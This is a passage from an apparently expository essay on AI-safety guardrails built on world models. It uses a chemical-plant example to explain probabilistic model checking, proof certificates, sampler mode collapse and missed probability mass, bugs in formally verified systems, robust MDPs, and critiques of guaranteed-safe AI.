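Let n be the probability that the vessel eventually ruptures if the pressure is normal now, and s the probability if there is a spike now. A rupture from the normal state requires a spike first, so n = 0.1s. From a spike, the vessel can rupture at once, or return to normal and rupture later, so s = 0.7n + 0.1. Solving these gives s ≈ 10.8% and n ≈ 1.1%. Starting from normal pressure, the model checker would therefore return true for the property "the probability of eventually reaching a rupture is at most 2%".

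The method can also handle choices with unknown probabilities. Suppose that during a spike an operator may override the automatic shutdown, after which the pressure returns to normal with probability 80% and the vessel ruptures with probability 20%. The model checker takes the worse option at each step. If the operator always overrides the shutdown, s = 0.8n + 0.2, so n is about 2.2% and the property is now false. A model with choices like this is a *Markov decision process*.

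Model checkers are complicated programs and may themselves be wrong. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faulty outside software as possible causes. They therefore have the model checker output a *certificate*, which is a short proof that a much simpler program can check. In the version without the operator, the certificate could be the claim that n is at most 1.2% and s at most 11%. To check it, put these numbers into the right-hand sides of the equations:

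0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011, which is at most 0.012

0.7 × 0.012 + 0.1 = 0.1084, which is at most 0.11

Neither result exceeds its claimed bound, which is enough to prove both bounds. The probability of a rupture within zero steps is 0 from either state, which is below both bounds. Applying the equations once gives the probability of a rupture within one step, applying them again gives the probability within two, and so on. The two inequalities ensure that these probabilities never rise above the bounds, however many steps there are. Chatterjee and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that certificates of this kind are sound and to produce a verified program that checks them.

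These methods work on much larger models than this one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol using models with more than 10^10 states, as well as analyses of airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft. The closest precedent for checking a sampled theory comes from biology, where mechanisms are often poorly understood and researchers use model checking to find out what a hypothesised model predicts. In one case, laboratory experiments on a cell-signalling pathway later confirmed the predictions.

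The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues apply to models with finitely many states. Bengio's 2024 proposal allowed hypotheses to be programs of any length, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever reaches a given state. A sampler whose theories are meant to come with proofs would have to use a more restricted language. Alternatively, the probability of harm can be estimated from many simulated runs, with a statistical guarantee of accuracy, but this works less well when the harm is very rare.

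The result holds only within the theory, whichever method is used. If a spike in the real plant leads to a rupture 30% of the time and a return to normal only 50% of the time, the real risk is about 3.2%, even though the proof correctly shows that the risk is at most 1.2% in the theory.

### Logical statements

A theory can also be a list of statements, for example:

1. If the valve opens while the reactor is hot, the pressure passes 12 bar.
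2. If the pressure passes 12 bar, the vessel ruptures.
3. Operators sometimes open the valve while the reactor is hot.
4. The vessel never ruptures.

Each statement is reasonable by itself, but they can't all be true. A program called a *solver* can detect the contradiction, even when it depends on hundreds of statements that no reader would think to put together. It can also find what a theory *entails*, meaning what must be true if the theory is true. The first two statements entail that opening the valve while the reactor is hot ruptures the vessel, because adding the opposite claim to them would produce a contradiction.

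If the statements only combine simple facts with "and", "or" and "not", a solver can always determine whether the theory entails a claim, although this may take an extremely long time. If the statements are about all or some members of an unlimited collection, a computer can eventually find a proof of anything the theory entails, but no algorithm can always tell when no proof exists.

A formal proof is easy to check once somebody has it. A small program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by a permitted rule, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician or an untrusted neural network. This makes formal proof attractive for AI safety, although the premises may still be false.

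A theory written in pure logic also can't be scored by likelihood unless it contradicts the data, in which case its likelihood is zero. "Hot weather can kill fish" is compatible with both a hundred dead fish and none, but doesn't determine how probable either is. To have a likelihood, the theory has to include probabilities, such as a 71% chance of a spike in an hour when the valve is open. It can then be checked in much the same way as a probabilistic program.

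### Scores can be audited, but the normaliser cannot

If there is a formula for a theory's prior and a way to calculate its likelihood, an auditor can multiply the two to get its score without even knowing how the sampler works. She can also compute how much more probable one theory is than another, because the normaliser Z cancels:

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = score(h₁) / score(h₂)

If the sampler drew V→S and "no edge" equally often over thousands of draws from the ten-hour record, the ratio of 3.1 would show that it was drawing at least one of them at the wrong rate.

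To find the posterior probability of either theory, however, she needs Z, which includes the scores of theories nobody has checked. Because scores are never negative, the scores she has checked add up to at most Z, so dividing a theory's score by their sum gives an upper bound on its posterior. In the earlier example, the collapsed sampler drew only S→V and "no edge". Checking both graphs shows that the posterior of S→V is at most 4/5, while the true value is 4/9. Checking more theories can lower the upper bound, but it gives no useful lower bound unless she can also bound the scores of the unchecked theories.

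Such a limit is hard to get because some unchecked theory may fit the data far better. Each of the three valve graphs gives the ten-hour record a probability below one in two million. If the valve and the pressure actually follow a timetable in the plant's control software, a theory that contained the timetable would give the record a probability of 1. If that theory took 15 more bits to write down than V→S, its prior would be about 33,000 times lower, but it would still score 76 times as high. An auditor who had checked only the three graphs could not know this.

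A reader can check a hypothesis's score only if the likelihood can be calculated from the hypothesis. This can sometimes be done even when the hypothesis contains a neural network. The small networks in JSP-GFN's hypotheses make them harder to read, but the networks' weights are part of each hypothesis, so the likelihood can still be calculated from it.

If the theory is in ordinary language and a separate network estimates how probable it makes the data, an auditor can't work out the likelihood from the theory alone. "Hot weather lowered the oxygen in the lake" doesn't imply a likelihood of 0.04, or any other number. The auditor can run the network again and get 0.04 again, but this only confirms what the network outputs. If the likelihood should have been 0.004, the theory's score is ten times too high, and any ratio that uses it is off by the same factor. The auditor therefore has to trust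 this network for these numbers, instead of the sampler.

### What the symbols stand for

A column headed "valve open" in the plant's records may show when the control room sent the command to open the valve, not when the valve opened. If the valve sometimes sticks, a theory about "valve open" is about commands. None of the checks described so far would reveal this, because the graph's score, the 1.1% risk of a rupture and the proof about the hot reactor would all be the same if every variable had a different name.

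Someone can trace a measured variable to an instrument, but a latent variable has no column in the data, so only its place in the theory gives it a meaning. Suppose a theory of the lake has two latent variables, "low oxygen" and "poison". Swapping the two names everywhere changes neither the likelihood nor any prediction about the fish. A careful reader may notice that "poison" now rises in hot weather, but such mistakes would be much harder to see among hundreds of less familiar variables. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues expect that using the same words in many contexts will anchor what the variables mean.

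This matters most for the variable a guardrail acts on. If "harm" in the theory effectively means injuries that people report to the plant's clinic, a proof that harm is unlikely doesn't cover a slow leak that makes people ill years later.

Size is another obstacle. Computers can check large theories reasonably fast. The shuffling test of Eulig and colleagues, for instance, took less than an hour on a graph with 200 variables. People read much more slowly. A theory of the economy or an ecosystem might have 5,000 mechanisms, and one person spending ten minutes reading each would need about five months of full-time work. A team could divide the reading, but then nobody would have read the whole theory, and some errors appear only when distant parts are combined. The sampler may also have drawn hundreds of such theories.

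### How well people find errors

Even a short theory helps a human reviewer only if she notices what is wrong with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some saw how the model worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

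In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at using it. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model's price was much too high. People who could see the workings stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the United States as a whole, gave the same result.

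The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the strange apartment. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, those who saw the model's workings were again worse at correcting the error, but there was no significant difference when a message warned people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

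The participants were laypeople correcting predictions, which is easier than auditing a theory but gives them less reason to study the model closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues clearly benefited from being able to read the model, because they saw that it valued bathrooms too highly and designed the misleading apartments accordingly. So the experiments are evidence against assuming that people will notice errors in a readable model, but they don't show that experts looking for errors gain nothing from reading it.

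*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested something closer to a safety audit. In the study, 62 people judged whether a set of formal rules guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. They could answer that the rules guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy the rules, or that the rules allowed a losing plan. On average, they were right 45% of the time. Half of the cases did guarantee a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have been right about 50% of the time.

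The participants did much better on rules that worked than on rules that allowed a loss, which are the ones a safety reviewer most needs to catch. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

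The task was new to all the participants, and professionals with more practice and more at stake might do better. But Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal rules were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors. They describe earlier research in which computer scientists trained in the formal language Z reverted to everyday reasoning when the symbols referred to real things. Familiar names may therefore make a theory easier to read but harder to check, because the reader may reason from what she already knows about valves instead of from the theory's rules.

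A computer could have worked out the answer to every capture-the-flag question. It would make sense to leave such questions to solvers and model checkers, and to have people judge what the variables refer to and whether the assumptions are true, since no calculation inside the theory can settle either.

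## What happens to a risk estimate when the sampler misses a hypothesis?

A risk estimate can be badly wrong even if checks confirm that, in every theory the sampler has drawn, the variables mean what their names suggest, the proofs are correct and the scores are right. The estimate is an average over the sampled theories, so a theory that the sampler never draws contributes nothing to it.

In the valve example, "no edge" has a score of 1, and V→S and S→V have scores of 4 each. Suppose that when an operator opens the valve, a dangerous spike follows with probability 30% under V→S and 2% under the other two graphs, in which the valve has no effect on the pressure. The correct average is

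4/9 × 0.30 + 4/9 × 0.02 + 1/9 × 0.02 ≈ 14.4%

The collapsed sampler draws only S→V and "no edge", so its average is 2%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the action if it used the correct sampler and permit it if it used the collapsed one. Someone who inspected both of the collapsed sampler's graphs would find nothing wrong with either.

### How large the error can be

Let M be the set of theories that the sampler misses, and let m be their combined posterior probability, the *missed mass*. Suppose the sampler is otherwise accurate, so it draws every other theory h with probability P(h | D)/(1 − m). The theories outside M then contribute (1 − m) times the sampler's estimate to the true average, and those in M contribute m times their own average risk:

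true risk = (1 − m) × (risk over the samples) + m × (risk under M)

The error is therefore m times the difference between the two risks. In the valve example, it is 4/9 × (0.30 − 0.02), or 12.4 percentage points. If the missed theories predict the same risk as the sampled ones, there is no error. If they predict less, the sampler overestimates the risk, and if they predict much more, it underestimates the risk dangerously.

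A sampler can also draw every theory but in the wrong proportions. The error in the risk estimate is then at most the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the posterior. This distance is the amount of probability we would have to move from theories the sampler draws too often to those it draws too rarely. Since each theory's risk lies between 0 and 1, moving that probability changes the average risk by at most the amount moved.

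Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, measures a sampler's coverage by this total shortfall and separates the shortfall in regions the sampler never enters from the shortfall in regions it enters too rarely. Either kind can mislead a guardrail. For example, if a sampler drew V→S one time in ten and kept the other two graphs in the right ratio, it would estimate the risk at 4.8%, and the guardrail would still permit the action.

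The identity would give a safety margin if someone could show that the missed mass m was small. In the worst case, harm is certain under every missed theory. Then, with a sampled risk of 2% and a threshold of 5%, the true risk is guaranteed to be below the threshold only if m is below about 3.1%. A much lower threshold, such as a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, would require m to be below one in a million even if every sampled theory gave zero risk.

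The error also doesn't average out over repeated decisions, because the same theory is missing every time. If operators open the valve ten times, the collapsed sampler's graphs give an 18% chance of at least one spike. The correct figure is about 53%, because ten openings would almost certainly produce at least one spike if V→S is true.

### Why the samples give no warning

People who train neural samplers often check them with *importance weights*. The weight of a theory is its score divided by the probability that the sampler draws it. A perfect sampler gives every theory the same weight, so unequal weights are a sign of error. The *effective sample size* (ESS) summarises this for n draws with weights w₁, …, wₙ:

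ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / (n Σ wᵢ²)

The effective sample size (ESS) is 100% if all the weights are equal and lower if they vary. For the collapsed sampler, "no edge" has a weight of 1 ÷ (1/5) = 5 and S→V has a weight of 4 ÷ (4/5) = 5, so the ESS is 100%.

| Sampler | Probability of drawing V→S | Estimated risk | Guardrail at 5% | ESS over many draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4/9 | 14.4% | Blocks | 100% |
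| Draws V→S too rarely | 1/10 | 4.8% | Permits | 43% |
| Collapsed | 0 | 2% | Permits | 100% |

The ESS detects the problem in the sampler that draws V→S too rarely, because V→S has a weight of 40 while the other weights are about 5.6, but it misses the larger error in the collapsed sampler. If a sampler drew V→S once in a million draws, the ESS would in theory be close to zero, but a test with a thousand draws would almost certainly contain no V→S, and the measured ESS would be 100%.

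*MDNS* (2025) makes the same argument using a target split evenly between two points and a sampler that always returns one of them. Xu proves more generally that a sampler's ESS is high if it is accurate on the part of the distribution it covers, however small that part is. In one of Xu's tests, the target had eight well-separated peaks in 16 dimensions, and the sampler reproduced one of them exactly. The ESS was between 0.979 and 0.996, although 87% of the probability was missing. Trained networks that had found only two of the eight peaks had an ESS between 0.907 and 0.965, with 78–87% of the probability missing.

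A sampler can therefore score better by leaving out the difficult parts of the distribution. *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (2026) describes this for networks that sample the shapes of molecules, which can maximise the ESS by sampling only one stable shape. Another version of the ESS does detect this collapse, but *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) notes that it requires draws from the true distribution. If such draws were available from the posterior over theories, there would be little need for the neural sampler.

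The Good–Turing estimator seems more promising because it is designed to estimate what a sample has missed. It uses the fraction of draws whose result appeared exactly once to estimate the total probability of everything that has not appeared yet. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's worst-case mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n, which for 1,000 draws means a typical error of no more than 2.5 percentage points.

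However, the estimate describes the distribution that produced the draws. In 1,000 draws, the collapsed sampler outputs "no edge" about 200 times and S→V about 800 times. No graph appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Zero is correct for this sampler, because its next draw won't be a new graph, but it doesn't measure the posterior probability of V→S. Even with a perfect sampler, the estimator would be of limited use for a one-in-a-million threshold, because an error of a percentage point would be far too large. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can estimate the missing mass accurately in relative terms for every distribution.

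Drawing more samples has the same limitation. If a sampler is correct, a theory with a posterior probability of 1% has a 95% chance of appearing within about 300 draws, since 0.99^300 is just under 0.05. V→S would have a 97% chance of appearing within six. After 300 draws without a harmful theory, one could reasonably conclude that such theories probably have little posterior probability, but only if one already knew that the sampler was correct, because the collapsed sampler would not produce V→S even in 300 million draws.

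A low training loss can't rule out a missed hypothesis either. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* proves that a small average loss limits the sampler's error, but the limit includes a coverage factor, which is large if training rarely visits the routes where the sampler and the posterior disagree. If training uses the sampler's own draws and the sampler picks V→S once in a million times, the factor is about 500,000. If it never picks V→S, the factor is infinite and the theorem sets no limit on the error.

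### Showing danger and showing safety

It takes less evidence to justify blocking an action than to justify permitting it. One plausible theory that predicts a serious risk is enough to block the valve action, but permitting it requires showing that all such theories together have little posterior probability, including any that were never sampled.

Suppose an auditor has only the collapsed sampler's two graphs, which have a combined score of 5 and give a risk of 2%. Another theory under which a spike is certain would raise the risk to 5% with a score of only 0.16, about 3% of the two graphs' combined score.

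Now suppose she finds V→S, and her estimate rises to 14.4%. This doesn't prove that the true risk is above 5%, because there may be undiscovered theories under which a spike is impossible. But those theories would need a combined score of 17, almost twice the total for the three known graphs, to bring the risk down to 5%. She has good reason to block the action unless somebody produces such theories.

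The low threshold causes this difference. If the guardrail blocked only actions with a risk above 50%, an undiscovered theory would need a score of 4.8 to reverse the decision based on the collapsed sampler, which is about the combined score of the two checked graphs. Guardrails against serious harm have low thresholds, so the asymmetry is strongest for them.

The auditor can't put a useful upper limit on the scores of theories she hasn't seen, because one of them, like the timetable in the control software, may fit the record far better than the three valve graphs. If the other theories predicted the ten-hour record perfectly, they would have more than 99.99% of the posterior, even if the three graphs had 99% of the prior. A longer record would raise that share, because the likelihoods of the three graphs would shrink further.

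Xu proves a general result of this kind for continuous distributions. For any method that checks the scores, and how they change nearby, at a finite number of points and with limited precision, there are two distributions that look the same at every point checked but differ by almost 100 percentage points in how much the sampler misses. The proof uses an additional peak placed far from all the points. If the set of graphs is finite, an auditor could in principle rule out such a peak by scoring all of them, which is easy with three but infeasible with the about 10^72 graphs possible for twenty variables.

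### Why a theory goes missing

The collapsed sampler lost V→S because it explored too little during training. Such a gap can last a long time. In *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, the sampler on a 100-state chain drew about 190,000 trajectories before it found the far end, which had about a third of the total probability.

More exploration can in principle fix this kind of omission, because the missing theory can be written down and scored. But if the network can't represent the right probabilities, more training may not help. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* shows that part of the resulting error has no effect on the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, so training can converge with that error still present.

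A different problem arises when the language for writing theories can't express the truth. Suppose pressure in the real plant pushes the valve further open, which raises the pressure again. A directed acyclic graph can't contain this loop. A perfect sampler over the three valve graphs would estimate the risk at 14.4%, even if the loop made a spike nearly certain. Its missed mass would be zero, because the posterior gives no probability to theories outside the language. The identity and the total variation bound compare the sampler only with the posterior, so neither would account for this error.

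When the true theory is not among those considered, the model is *misspecified*, and more data doesn't fix that. Deleu (2024) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Generative Flow Networks*, that Bayesian averaging assumes exactly one of the theories under consideration generated the data. Under that assumption, the posterior typically concentrates on the true theory as data accumulate, but if all the theories are false, it tends to concentrate on whichever fit the data best. Averaging over those theories gives little protection, because they may all be wrong about the same thing.

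### Graphs that passive data cannot distinguish

V→S and S→V are *Markov equivalent*, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same *v-structures*, places where two unconnected variables both have arrows into a third. If the plant also has an alarm, A, then V→S→A and V←S←A are equivalent, but V→S←A is equivalent to neither. Without further assumptions, we can't tell equivalent graphs apart by observing the plant for longer.

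Some critics of the Scientist AI argue that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, and so may give dangerous advice. In an example from Deleu, high barometer readings go with good weather, and moving the needle by hand shows that the readings don't cause the weather.

When the data don't determine an edge's direction, a correct posterior gives some probability to every graph in the equivalence class, as Deleu points out, provided the prior does too. With a much longer record from the plant, the probability of "no edge" would become negligible, and V→S and S→V would each have a probability of one half. The estimated risk would then be 16%, and the guardrail would block the action even though the direction was still unknown. Additional assumptions, such as non-linear effects with a particular kind of noise, also sometimes make it possible to infer the direction from passive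 data.

I find the reply convincing for an exact posterior, but it leaves two problems.

The sampler may miss one of the two directions, and passive data will never reveal the omission. S→V predicts future records of the plant exactly as well as V→S does, so a sampler that draws only S→V will pass every test on new observations and keep estimating the risk at 2%.

The data also never correct the prior's preference between equivalent graphs. Suppose V→S takes three more bits to write in the language than S→V, so the length-based prior makes it one eighth as probable. With a long record, V→S has a posterior probability of 1/9, the estimated risk is 5.1%, and the guardrail blocks the action. If the difference is four bits instead, the probability is 1/17, the risk is 3.6%, and the guardrail permits the action. The decision would depend on a detail of the notation, even with a perfect sampler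 and unlimited passive data.

An experiment could settle the matter. Suppose that, starting from the original scores of 1, 4 and 4, the engineer opens the valve in ten separate hours and sees no spike. This result has a probability of about 3% under V→S and 82% under the other graphs, so the posterior probability of V→S falls from 44% to under 3%. The estimated risk falls to about 2.8%, which is below the threshold. But opening the valve is the action the guardrail is supposed to block. She could run the test at low pressure instead, though she would then have to assume that the valve has the same effect at full pressure.

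## Does a model written by experts have the same gap?

Suppose the chemical plant hires an expert to write a model by hand instead of training a sampler. She decides that S→V is correct, builds her model on it, and proves that opening the valve carries a 2% risk of a dangerous spike. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the risk is 2% if the model is true. It gives no information about the risk under V→S, which the model leaves out.

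A single model written by an expert is in effect a sample of one theory. Here that theory is S→V, which has a posterior probability of 4/9, so the expert's model misses 5/9 of the posterior probability, more than the 4/9 that the collapsed sampler misses. Both give a risk of 2%, while the correct average is 14.4%.

The expert may still do better than the sampler, because she can use knowledge that is not in the hourly record. If she has seen how the pipes are connected, she may know that pressure can't move the valve. She can also write down what she left out on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues value hand-written models partly because the people who write them can say where the models apply. But she can't list what never occurred to her.

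Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a proof shows that the system is safe according to the model, the system will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, this bound is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand. The proof doesn't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it, which is much like estimating a sampler's missed mass.

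### Bugs in verified programs

Software is a favourable case for hand-written models, because people built the computers and networks that the models describe. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with machine-checked proofs. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even if a computer crashes or the network loses a message. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it under difficult conditions, and found 16 bugs.

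| Location of the bugs | Number | Example of a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network and disk (the *shim layer*) | 11 | One read from the network returns the whole of a client's request |
| Verification tools | 3 | The operating system never sends the checker a signal while it is running |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification requires the system to carry out each request exactly once |

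Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, and one of the nine could also lose data. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed both.

The closest parallel to a missing hypothesis is a bug in code that Verdi's tools generated from the verified part. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server trying to help it catch up ran out of a particular kind of memory and crashed. The proof did not rule out this crash because the model did not include memory.

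The specification bugs show that a proof can also establish less than its readers think. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification didn't cover duplicates, but someone who relied on the proof without reading the specification closely might not have known.

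Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found none in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the computers reach agreement. Mature programs without proofs have many such bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim-layer bugs either. So verification seems to have worked very well on the parts it covered. The study included only three research prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs it missed, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes a similar gap between specification and code in programs that use the same protocol as Verdi, but Antithesis sells software testing and has an interest in finding such gaps.

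The false assumptions were also concentrated in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts met. This let Fonseca and colleagues build a toolkit that deliberately violated such assumptions, for instance by duplicating messages, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Doing this for a model of a lake would be much harder, because no short piece of code contains most of the assumptions.

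### One proof for a whole range of models

Instead of giving exact probabilities, the expert can specify only the limits within which they lie. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys models of this kind and describes the calculation as a game against an adversary called "nature", which always chooses the worst probabilities within the limits.

Suppose the expert is unsure of the numbers in the earlier model of a batch of chemicals, and replaces them with intervals.

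| Current state | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Normal | 8–12%: the pressure spikes; otherwise the batch finishes safely |
| Spike | 5–30%: the vessel ruptures; 5–30%: the plant shuts down safely; otherwise the pressure returns to normal |

In the worst case, 12% of normal periods lead to a spike and 30% of spikes lead to a rupture. Only 5% of spikes end in a safe shutdown, so the other 65% return to normal, where another spike may follow. As before, let n and s be the probabilities of an eventual rupture from the normal state and from a spike. Then

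n = 0.12s and s = 0.65n + 0.30,

which gives s ≈ 32.5% and n ≈ 3.9%.

A short certificate proves a slightly looser bound, that n is at most 4% and s at most 33%:

0.12 × 0.33 = 0.0396, which is at most 0.04

0.65 × 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.326, which is at most 0.33

Any other probabilities within the intervals would make the left-hand sides smaller, so these two lines cover infinitely many models. They cover the original model, with its 1.1% risk, and the plant with a 3.2% risk for which the earlier proof gave a false assurance. They also cover a plant whose probabilities change from batch to batch within the intervals.

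A model that includes every behaviour of the real system, and perhaps some impossible ones, is an *over-approximation*. If harm is rare in everything the model allows, it is at least as rare in reality. A finite sample of exact theories is an *under-approximation* of the range they come from, because it leaves out almost all of that range. Suppose a sampler draws theories from these intervals but never draws one in which more than 15% of spikes end in a rupture. The highest risk in its sample is about 2%, although the intervals allow 3.9%. Drawing more theories can raise the highest risk found, but can't rule out a higher one.

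This is a real advantage of the expert's model, but the bound can be too high. Suppose frequent spikes are always mild, so that 30% of spikes can end in a rupture only in a plant where spikes follow 8% of normal periods. The highest possible risk is then 2.5%, so the 3.9% bound is correct but too pessimistic. Suilen and colleagues explain that the limits can include such links between probabilities, but that this affects how hard the worst case is to compute. Wider intervals are safer, but they raise the bound. If the expert allowed for spikes after 20% of normal periods and ruptures after half of all spikes, the bound would be 11%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold would stop production.

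The bound also depends on having the right states and transitions. This model allows a rupture only during a pressure spike, but a vessel weakened by earlier spikes might also rupture at normal pressure. Adding a 2% chance of this raises the worst-case risk to 6.1%, which is above both the certified bound and the threshold. Over-approximation therefore handles uncertainty about the numbers in the expert's model, but it doesn't help with a mechanism she left out.

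Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. They suggest listing possible behaviours without probabilities and requiring the proof to hold for each. The earlier model with an operator who may override the shutdown worked this way.

A neural network could also write theories that contain intervals, so each sampled theory would cover infinitely many exact ones. But such a theory gives the data a range of likelihoods and so has no single score. The sampler would need another rule to set how often it draws that theory. *Safeguarded AI* describes a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, that tries to extend these methods. One aim is a mathematical language that can "soundly over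 approximate" a wide range of real systems while representing several kinds of uncertainty.

### How the guaranteed-safe AI paper ranks world models

Dalrymple and colleagues also treat over-approximation as a sign of a good world model. The higher levels of their ranking either require over-approximation or need no model. A neural sampler normally belongs at level 2.

| Level | World model | Approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues place there |
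|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models | Neural samplers; programs written by language models |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Programs written by language models, if experts audit them |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Models built up from physics; hand-written models; possibly the machine-generated ones, with more checks |
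| 5 | None; the safety specification has to hold in every possible world | Some hand-written approaches |

A *sound abstraction* is a simplified model that allows everything the detailed laws allow, so level 4 requires over-approximation. A sampler could reach level 4 only if someone proved that its theories together allow everything physics allows. People can't prove this by reading the theories one at a time. Level 3 doesn't require over-approximation, since an expert audit can remove bad theories but doesn't reveal all the good ones that are missing.

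The ranking seems generous to hand-written models. Dalrymple and colleagues put them at level 4 or 5, with examples that include both aircraft controllers and epidemic simulators. An aircraft controller works in a setting that engineers know well and partly control. An ordinary epidemic simulator contains rough guesses about how people meet and how they respond to news, and nobody has derived it from physics. It seems to belong at level 3 at best.

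The levels also measure how much safety each approach would provide "if successfully implemented". A sampler that never draws V→S is not a successful implementation, so we can't use the ranking to decide how much to trust a sampler with unknown coverage. Dalrymple and colleagues expect larger networks and longer training to bring a sampler closer to the true posterior. They suggest that sampling could at least help estimate the remaining error, but the collapsed valve sampler would get a perfect score on the usual test of this kind.

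### Guarantees about the physical world

Some critics think that even the higher levels are unrealistic for most dangers from AI. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of errors in its own code. The proof did not cover the landing itself or the possibility that a defective transistor would stop the computer. According to one analysis the essay cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

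Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to control the manufacture of harmful DNA, among other dangers. The essay argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person requires simulating the virus and the body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the body would also need an accurate starting point, but mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said such proposals require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

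The simulation argument is too strong as a general objection, because a useful guarantee may concern something much narrower than harm. A reader who replied to the essay pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. This would require checking each order against a list of forbidden sequences, not simulating a body. The critics' objection does apply to another example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a system that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to keep the risk of harmful uses of any sequence below a bound. The narrower guarantee is feasible because it doesn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

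Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee where knowledge is poor. This is reasonable if somebody can estimate the uncertainty, but it depends on numbers like ε. Another is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't show that the models they want are possible, because the system might predict well using weights that nobody can read. It also needs to predict only the results of its own plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan it might try.

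They also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing models, because explicit assumptions are easier to dispute and test. But it does not show that the assumptions are true, or that the resulting guarantee is strong enough.

Their most practical answer is to monitor the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and to switch to a trustworthy backup if any appear. They also suggest limiting how long a system may operate before someone has to verify it again. At the plant, monitoring would help if spikes became more frequent than the model allowed, but not if the first sign of weakened metal was a rupture.

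*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* also objects that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of her. She might have to take the machine apart to rule out a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Nora Ammann, who directs the ARIA programme, lists much the same difficulty among the problems that still need work in its newest plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over more of the search for proofs. People will then have to examine those parts especially carefully. This fits what Fonseca and colleagues found in the three verified programs.

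The programme's aims have changed too. In November 2025, David Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would no longer concentrate on controlling physical systems such as power grids and would instead build more general verification tools, perhaps beginning with a formally verified firewall. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple announced his departure in April 2026 and has since turned to a different approach to AI safety.

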